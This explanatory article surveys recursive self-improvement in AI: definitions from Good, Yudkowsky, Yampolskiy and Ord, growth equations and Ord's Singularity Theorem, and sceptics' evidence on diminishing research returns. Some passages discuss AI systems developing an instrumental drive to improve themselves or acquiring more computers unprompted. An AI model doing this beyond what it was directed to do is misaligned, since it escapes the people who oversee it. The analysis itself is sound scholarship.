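# Recursive self-improvement in artificial general intelligence: would it speed up, and would the system want it?

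## What it means for a machine to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which then helps to make the next improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but he added a condition that people often omit when they quote him, which was that the machine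 be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may not arrive faster and faster. They might shrink with each round, or each might take longer than the last, so that progress slows or stalls. J. Storrs Hall noted a related gap in the argument in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). Even if people can eventually build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine can do the same, it does not follow logically that either can go on improving without limit.

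The other is motive. Good wrote that the machine *could* design better machines and that an explosion *would* then occur, but something has to set the machine to work in between. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he had written that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In that version people put the machine to work, so the motive is theirs.

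Good's machine is far above human level. Most discussion now starts lower, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at about the performance of the median person across a very broad set of tasks. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as outperforming large groups of experts.) The median person cannot do AI research, so a system could meet this threshold and still be no use at improving itself, while a system with uneven abilities might miss it but be excellent at AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect numbers to make up some of the difference, since a company can run many copies of an AGI, each faster than a human researcher.

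A *successor* is the changed or newly built system produced by one round of improvement. *Self-modification* is any change a system makes to any part of itself, whether or not it is an improvement. Some computer viruses, for example, constantly rewrite their own code to escape detection but still do exactly the same thing. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the term only for changes like these, which leave the underlying method the same. The wider meaning is more useful for AI because it is often unclear in advance whether a change will help.

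### Getting better at improving

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system designed to improve itself. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, defines it as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Such a system might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting.

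In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work at the start. The AI would at first do only what an optimising compiler does, which is to translate human-written code into machine instructions and make the result run faster. Later it would understand and improve a handful of its own components. It would then take over a large share of the work, with people still supplying the creative steps, and after that it would make the same kinds of improvement as its programmers, only less well. He warned against relying on self-improvement to make an unintelligent program intelligent, because a system needs a good deal of intelligence before it can improve itself much.

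Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement, and most later definitions rest on that distinction. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, gains in the material make further gains easier, but the improver stays constant. Human culture has grown explosively in this way, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while the brain that acquires it has stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the improver. Yampolskiy's version is that the system must get "better at getting better".

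Yampolskiy's example of a loop that looks recursive but fails this test is an optimising compiler applied to its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, but after a few more passes the gain is zero, because a faster compiler finds the same optimisations as before, only sooner. By his account, buying more memory also fails the test, because it makes the system bigger but no better at design. Inventing a faster kind of memory would pass.

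Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a long online debate about how much the word "recursive" can explain. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky proposed that a process is recursive when its final output feeds back into the design of an optimiser near the start of the chain. He compared this to reinvesting bond payments rather than holding a single bond. If someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year, their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If they use the payments to buy more bonds, which yield more payments, their income compounds.

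Hanson replied that his ordinary economic examples also had new feedback loops. Better transport lets people trade on a larger scale, which supports a more specialised economy, including transport specialists who improve transport further. This seems to be a fair criticism of the definition. Such feedback is common in economic history, so finding a loop in AI research is little evidence of how explosive the resulting growth will be. That depends on how much each round of improvement yields and how long it takes, which growth equations try to capture.

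### What there is to rewrite

Early accounts of seed AI described a program that people had written and that a clever enough program could read. The entry on recursive self-improvement at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, predicts that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed to do so. Today's leading systems are neural networks. For such a system, "its own code" can mean at least five things, which differ greatly in how much a rewrite could change and how long it would take.

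In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the second of these quantities the *generation time*, which is the time needed to go once around the loop, from one system to its improved successor. He lists six loops by which AI could improve AI, and they map fairly well onto the parts of a modern system.

**The program itself.** A bare working version of the code that runs a language model fits in a few hundred lines. The code combines the input with a very large store of numbers, layer after layer, to produce an output. A model can edit this code and test the result within minutes or hours. Most edits make the system faster or cheaper to run without changing its answers. A deeper edit, such as rearranging the layers, generally leaves the old numbers unsuited to the new design, so someone has to train it.

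The weights are the numbers that hold most of what the system can do. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. No person wrote them, and nobody can read through them as a programmer reads a program. The practical way to change them is more training, which repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to improve scores on chosen examples or tasks. Ord's list includes AI that develops ways to fine-tune its own weights like this. A small run can finish in hours, but Genewein and colleagues report that at the largest companies, the later training stages have begun to use as much computing power as the initial stage, or more. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so a model in daily use does not become more skilled by working.

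The **scaffold**, which Ord calls the harness, is an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Because it consists of readable code and plain text, it is the part that most resembles the old idea of a program rewriting itself. Ord estimates that producing a better scaffold takes seconds. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the model stays the same may find some improvements, but he thinks this loop is very unlikely to take off on its own.

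**The training process.** Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. AI could make pretraining more efficient, so that the next model arrives earlier, or change it so that the next model is more capable. Ord counts these as separate loops and says that designing better pretraining takes months. The result is a successor with new weights, while the system that designed the improvement doesn't become more capable itself.

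AI could improve its hardware by designing better chips for existing factories, which would still have to make and deliver them. It could also develop new tools and processes for making chips, which would take longer. Ord gives the example of replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on current chips, and estimates that this would take decades. Genewein and colleagues add that faster thinking cannot speed up physical manufacturing without limit, and that even purely digital researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

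Deeper changes to the system take longer. A round of self-improvement that takes seconds can change only a thin outer layer, while one that retrains the weights from scratch takes months. An AI that rewrote itself thousands of times in an afternoon would be changing only its scaffold, or perhaps a few hundred lines of code.

Yudkowsky thought it would be "biological chauvinism" to suppose that people could build a human-level AI but that the AI could never learn to improve its own source code, a problem people had by assumption already solved. That argument still has force, but the problem people have solved is how to *train* such systems. A machine with its makers' skills could run a better training process, but it would still need time for the training and money for the computing power.

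### Ability, directive and drive

A surgeon with a damaged knee might have the skill and instruments to operate on herself, using a local anaesthetic and a mirror. But most surgeons in her position would go to a colleague, so we can infer almost nothing from her *ability* about whether she will do it.

Now suppose she works at a remote station and her employer orders her to operate. The order is a *directive*, because the aim comes from someone else, and she may have no view of her own about the knee. For an AI system, a directive can be an instruction given while it is in use or an objective that its makers built in during training. A seed AI whose designers gave it the goal of becoming more intelligent has a directive, however independently it then behaves. Ord notes that leading AI companies now talk openly of having AI do more and more of the work of designing its successor.

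Suppose instead that nobody has ordered the surgeon to operate on her own knee, but she badly wants to climb a mountain next spring and her knee isn't up to it. She chooses surgery only because it would help her climb. An *instrumental drive* is a tendency to pursue something because it helps with other goals, without being told to and without valuing it for itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a capable system such a drive to improve itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more guarded. They accept that resources or freedom of action can become valuable to a system as means, but say this depends on the system and its constraints. The surgeon's case gives their position some support. Her wish to climb is a reason to want a better knee, but the risk of her hand shaking halfway through is a reason to let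 someone else operate, or not to have the operation.

Evidence about a model's ability to improve itself, how well it follows directives, and its drive to improve itself is easily confused. If a model improves its scaffold after a researcher asks it to, the experiment bears on ability and on how well the model follows directives, but not on drive. A model that leaves its own files alone when it has the chance to change them may lack the drive or the ability, or may have had no reason to change them during that task.

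### One term, two meanings

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean both a single program editing itself and a whole company using AI to build its next AI. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the phrase often serves as "magic words" that seem to explain everything, and its two meanings are part of that problem.

Yampolskiy's definition is among the narrower ones. He requires gains that grow from round to round, and he separates *direct* self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from an *indirect* form in which people and AI work together. He includes human scientists using steadily better software tools only with qualification, because the scientists themselves do not improve. By his standard, no working example existed in 2015. Ord defines the term "very inclusively". He counts cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of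 it, systems that edit their own files and systems that build something entirely new. He even counts loops whose gains soon fizzle out. "AI is already improving itself recursively" can therefore be true by Ord's definition and false by Yampolskiy's, even if both agree on the facts.

Genewein and colleagues describe self-improvement as AI assisting its own research and development. In the narrowest sense, this means AI produces better code and designs. They also include AI producing better data for its successors to learn from, and groups of AI systems dividing up their work and putting the effort they save into further specialisation. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows how much a system can improve through data alone. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself. Its basic design stayed fixed throughout, so a definition of self-improvement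 that requires rewritten source code would exclude it.

It is also unclear what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy asks what has improved if several rounds of rewriting replace most of a program. He suggests avoiding the question by speaking of a system that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. Either reading works for measuring the speed of improvement. The question is harder to avoid in a discussion of motive, because a system deciding whether to build its replacement has to expect that the replacement will pursue the same goals.

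The broad sense is the better default because it covers both a single program and a company. Growth models and measurements of research speed inside AI companies use it because they concern the combined output of people, models and computers, and no system has to modify itself. Experiments that let an agent rewrite its own scaffold test the narrow sense. Arguments about whether a system would want to improve itself usually start from the narrow sense too, with one system deciding whether to change itself in light of its goals. Much of that reasoning also applies to a system that could build a successor instead.

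## The case that self-improvement would speed up

Good argued in one paragraph that the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into premises, so that anyone who doubted the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He thought AI+ would follow AI fairly soon, because people can usually improve a method that has just worked. In his argument, the explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++.

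Chalmers based that step on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines, but added the assumption that each machine would surpass its designer by at least as much as that designer had surpassed its own. Enough of these improvements would add up to AI++.

Chalmers called the assumption about the size of each step the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His argument needs this to be true only for one kind of system that people can build, and for perhaps a hundred steps. To support the thesis, he compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had his predecessors' mathematics to work with, so it doesn't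 show how much intelligence alone contributed. Chalmers accepted that the returns on intelligence might diminish instead, and called this perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. If good programs can write better programs, and better programs also reason better about science, both abilities rise together. The strength of the link is an open question. Chalmers found a link to scientific ability more plausible than a link to the capacity for happiness.

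The arguments so far concern the ability to build the next system. Chalmers qualified his premises with "absent defeaters", and he thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would lack the motive to build it, or would have a motive not to.

The proportionality thesis, even if true, doesn't make progress speed up. Suppose every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. A hundredfold gain then takes 49 generations. If each generation takes two years, that is 98 years of steady exponential growth. For the growth rate to rise, either the percentage gain must increase from one generation to the next, or the generations must get shorter. Chalmers thought both were plausible. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger, and AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

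### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment problem. A system uses its ability to think to improve that ability, and can then use the gain to improve itself further. He asked how fast a system could improve if it tried, and set aside whether it would want to.

He illustrated the possible outcomes with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Yudkowsky described three corresponding futures for AI:

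- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each round of improvement yields less than the last, and the process soon stops. Even millions of copies of a brilliant scientist accomplish little more than one.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI speeds up growth gradually, as a growing part of a world economy that already reinvests its gains. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short rounds).** One system improves its own software or acquires more computers, reinvests the gains quickly and pulls far ahead of everyone else.

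Fermi's reactor also shows how much the length of a round matters. Its *k*, the return per neutron, was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of the split atoms. If all the neutrons had been immediate and *k* had been the same, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

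For this reason Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system to begin with its own code and rented computers, and to leave new chip factories until later. An investment that gains 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies a stake by more than 6,300 in a year, so it is better than one that multiplies the stake by 100 in the same time.

His main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus*. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer. Brain size is further evidence. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little further benefit, gains in efficiency could have led to smaller brains that used less energy. Instead, the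 brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Natural selection improved those brains, but cleverer brains did not make natural selection work any better. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a mind improved itself, so that each gain made it better at achieving the next. His answer was "bottleneck or breakthrough": a system too weak to improve itself much would stall unless people helped it, and a system past some threshold would accelerate rapidly. He expected few systems to fall in between.

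He also discussed several weaknesses in the inference from evolution. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could hide the fact that further improvements were getting harder. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets people pool what they learn, and a species can acquire language only once. Improving a brain by random mutation may also be harder or easier than improving an AI by design. The fossil record is therefore reasonable evidence that brains had not run into steeply diminishing returns by the time they reached human level, but it doesn't provide a figure for the returns on AI research.

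Yudkowsky thought the threshold was well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, so the designer of an intelligent system need not be better than people at everything. His upper estimate was a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann that could do more research, and follow longer chains of it, than human scientists ever had. He argued that if this system could not improve on itself, people could not improve on it either. His median guess lay between this system and an improved version of today's optimising compilers.

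The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same relation in one line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that people or machines put into making the system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If people put in constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Once the system does most of the work on itself, effort rises with its intelligence, and growth becomes exponential. For growth to be faster still, effort must rise faster than intelligence, or recalcitrance must fall.

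Bostrom called a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence *slow* if it took decades or centuries, *moderate* if it took months or years, and *fast* if it took minutes to days. In one of his worked examples, recalcitrance stays constant and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to a critic of Bostrom's book, stresses that he did not believe that figure. Bostrom wrote that recalcitrance would rise as the system neared the physical limits of computing, if not sooner, and that his equations were "intended for illustration only".

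The ratio clarifies the argument but adds no evidence for it. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were one-off gains. A new human-level AI might read the whole internet, for example, or move to much more hardware, but its developers would probably have used both before it reached human level. The case for a fast transition then depends on an enormous rise in optimisation power. The participant accepted that a promising project would attract more effort, but thought it a much bigger step to claim that one project could come to rival the rest of the world.

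### Faster researchers, faster computers

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already worked out a case in which effort does rise enormously. He estimated in 1985 that the computing a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. The human researchers who produced this improvement think at much the same speed every year. Solomonoff asked what would happen if the researchers were computer programs, so that a dollar would buy more research as computing got cheaper.

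A simplified version of his example, which Ord and others use, starts with a doubling of computer speed that takes two years. AI researchers running on the new machines work twice as fast, so their next doubling takes one year. The doubling after that takes six months, followed by three months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … years never passes 4, because each new term covers half the remaining distance. By the end of the fourth year, the researchers would have completed infinitely many doublings. Chalmers combined this speedup with gains in intelligence. If each machine can design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, 49 generations that would take 98 years at a constant speed would fit into just under four.

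Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a point at which AI already matched the whole community of computer scientists, and assumed that people would keep buying more machines. The AI researchers made computing cheaper, so the same budget bought more AI researchers. If people spent enough each year to buy another AI community as large as the human one at the starting price, the equations reached infinity in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped working at that point. For the middle budget, he instead forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

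In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, computing speed starts with a doubling time of 18 months and reaches infinity after three years. He did not take this literally, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thought the argument was right that progress in computing depends on the people behind it, so faster researchers should make faster progress. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It would be odd to assume that such minds would still need 18 months to produce their next generation of computers.

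The halving series, though, requires the tenth doubling to take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI researchers would have to design a chip twice as fast as the last one, get it made and start running on it.

### The growth equation

Most recent models leave the hardware alone and ask whether AI could improve its own software fast enough to accelerate. Ord describes how several of them adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

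dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

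The exponent β (beta) is above zero to account for good ideas becoming harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage falls as the technology advances, so a fixed workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that real economies had grown steadily because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

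AI supplies researchers in another way. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power that a company devotes to research. Assume also that AI can do this research as well as people can, and does all of it. The amount of research labour is then the computing power multiplied by the efficiency:

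L = CA

Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

*A* now appears once because it is the technology that researchers are improving, and once because it determines how many researchers there are, so its two exponents add up. If the amount of computing power stays fixed, then δ C^λ is a constant, which we can call *k* (not the *k* of the nuclear reactor). The equation becomes

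dA/dt = k A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The *returns exponent*, *r*, is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the extra AI labour more than makes up for the harder problems. The result is *self-sustaining acceleration*, growth that keeps speeding up without any more computing power or human researchers.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, so r is 1.5. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company has twice as much AI labour, which makes research about 1.68 times as productive. But the remaining problems are harder, which divides that figure by about 1.19. The percentage growth rate is therefore about 1.41 times what it was, and the next doubling takes about 71% as long. r would have to be 2 for each doubling to take half as long as the last, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's example. In Jones's equation, r can't quite reach 2 because λ is at most 1 and β is above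 zero.

The following table shows how much *r* matters. In each column *A* starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A^r, with time in years.

| Time (years) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With *r* at 0.5, the software keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. With *r* at 1, growth is exponential. With *r* at 1.5, the curve has a *vertical asymptote* (which Ord and others also call a singularity) at two years, so it passes every finite level before that date. After six months, the three columns are still hard to tell apart. For *r* above 1, the asymptote arrives after 1 ÷ (*r* − 1) years, so an *r* of 1.1 would put it ten years away and an *r* of 1.01 a hundred. A small error in estimating *r* can therefore move the date by decades or remove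 the asymptote altogether.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The claim is that a curve of this shape might fit well over a very large range of capability before growth reaches some limit. Someone can therefore accept the growth model while rejecting its predictions for the last few days.

A more basic limitation is that the model leaves out intelligence. If *A* rises a thousandfold, the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, or the same number a thousand times as fast, but each one is no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion. Modellers chose efficiency because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Ord suggests treating the result as roughly a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also spend some of their time making themselves more intelligent. But he points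 out that unlimited computing might not be enough for tasks where nobody can reliably grade the answers, since much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks with answers that a program can check. Chalmers saw the same gap between a capacity that amplifies itself and the capacities people care about.

### How long each round takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth faster than exponential always leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this results from the equation's form, and that growth can accelerate forever without such an asymptote.

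One of Ord's examples is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, as it does when r is above 1, but more slowly. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* still has a finite value on every future date. A curve has an asymptote if the time it needs for each small gain, added up all the way to infinity, comes to a finite total. The total is finite for A² but infinite for A log A. Ord thinks growth like A log A could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one benefited a little from having more colleagues. However, few formulas grow faster than exponentially without reaching an asymptote, and he would have treated this possibility as little more than a footnote without a further argument about time.

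All these equations describe continuous growth, in which each gain immediately helps produce the next, but AI research comes in rounds. A half-trained model can't do the work of the finished one, and a new chip can't speed up research until a factory has made it. Ord therefore replaced the smooth curve with steps and tracked the generation time, which is how long each round takes.

The difference is large. If *A* starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A² continuously, it reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and it goes vertical after exactly one year. Now suppose that each round takes a year and adds A² at the end. The values are then

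1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, …

After one year, when the continuous curve has gone to infinity, the stepped version has reached 2. It still grows explosively and exceeds three million after five years, but every value is finite, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. The same is true of shorter rounds if their length is fixed. With monthly rounds that each add a twelfth of *A*², *A* is about 6.9 after a year and 5.9 million after eighteen months.

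The only way to get an asymptote is to make the rounds themselves shorter and shorter. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. Capability goes to infinity by some finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about getting through infinitely many steps.
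- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the *boundlessness condition*.

If infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time and their total gain has no upper limit, capability passes every finite level by the end of that time. Both conditions are necessary, because finitely many rounds can produce only a finite gain, and if the total gain has a limit, capability can't pass a fixed level however many rounds there are.

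Self-improvement reaches an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, there is no asymptote, because the total eventually passes any number of years. The thousandth round takes less than nine hours, but the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4.

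Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the length of the rounds shrinks like 1, ½, ⅓, and each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no asymptote. In another, the rounds shorten only slightly faster and each adds less capability than the one before (1, then ½, then ⅓), yet capability goes to infinity in a finite time. Larger gains from each round therefore matter much less to an asymptote than the standard equation suggests. As long as the gains don't shrink too quickly, whether there is an asymptote depends on the time between them.

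Doubling time, a more familiar measure of growth, can hide this. In the yearly sequence above, *A* first takes a year to double. As *A* grows from 1806 to the next value, its average doubling time is about five weeks, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the generation time is still a year, so there is no asymptote.

The simplified version of Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, since each round doubles computer speed and takes half as long as the last. Its mathematics is sound, but it requires rounds to shrink to minutes and then towards zero. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop could do this. Redesigning a scaffold is already quick, but he expects the improvements to run out soon. If rounds have a minimum length, the process can grow no faster than it would if every round took that minimum, so it can't grow without limit in a finite time.

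### Fast growth without an asymptote

Ord's theorem removes the infinities from the original case, but its main defenders had not taken those literally, and much of the acceleration remains. Suppose each round of research makes AI 10% more capable and takes a year. If AI gradually takes over the research and shortens the rounds to a week, and nobody can make them any shorter, growth becomes exponential again. But AI now becomes about 142 times as capable each year, instead of 10% more capable.

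Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might well go through four stages. First, AI improves at a steady exponential rate that human researchers set. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential for as long as it keeps falling. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the gains run out and capability levels off. The proportionality thesis fits this sequence well. A constant percentage gain per round, which Chalmers needed for at least a limited number of steps, is enough to produce all of it, and the speeding up comes from the shorter rounds.

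This pattern would be very hard to recognise while it was happening. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would suggest an approaching asymptote. Ord shows that the growth rate could keep rising by the same amount every month without ever producing one. No finite run of measurements can settle whether an asymptote is coming, because faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch. He still counts an estimate of *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against.

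Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a fairly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A logarithmic scale can make accelerating growth look steady, but it can't remove a true asymptote, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other scales can create an asymptote that means very little. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity when the system has only reached 100% reliability on the tasks being measured.

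Growth could be dangerous without being faster than exponential. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

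## The case that self-improvement would slow down

In the growth equation, progress can accelerate, but it fades if the returns exponent *r* is below 1. Sceptics think progress is more likely to fade, or that something the equation leaves out would slow it first.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a simple example. Suppose a system can improve itself without end, but each gain is half as large as the one before. If the first gain is half of the starting level, the total comes to

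1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

so the system never gets beyond twice its original ability. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, applies similar reasoning to his ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. If a system becomes harder to improve in proportion to its intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence rises by about the same amount every year. The paper is wrong that Bostrom never mentioned rising recalcitrance, but his explosion does depend on recalcitrance staying low for long enough.

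Neither example shows how quickly the gains would shrink in practice, so sceptics look mostly to the history of research in other fields.

### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper (Bloom and colleagues, 2017) found that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

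Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that these results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant *percentage* growth. By this definition, a team that added the same number of transistors to a chip every year would be having fewer and fewer ideas. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. That is the right question for self-improvement anyway, because the dispute is about whether growth can be exponential or faster.

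The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he also gives the example of new medicines. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

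Research problems do seem to get harder over time, but progress can still speed up if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of computer chips doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling required about 14% more researchers than the last. If those researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would have supplied roughly 100% more of them. In the economy as a whole, by contrast, a 23-fold rise in research effort did not make growth any faster. Whether self-improvement slows down therefore depends on how AI software compares with these cases.

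### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the ratio λ/β, which compares the benefit of extra researchers with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This ratio is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. Dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives a rough estimate of the ratio, which is about 5 for chips. For Stockfish, a chess program that its developers updated often between 2013 and 2024, the paper estimates about 0.83. At that value, chess software that did its own research would improve more and more slowly. The paper's results for other kinds of software were mixed.

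They also explain why such estimates are fragile. A count of the researchers behind Stockfish could include only the few people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group can grow far faster than the broad one, so the choice between them changes the estimate. Often, no measure of research effort explained a technology's history significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

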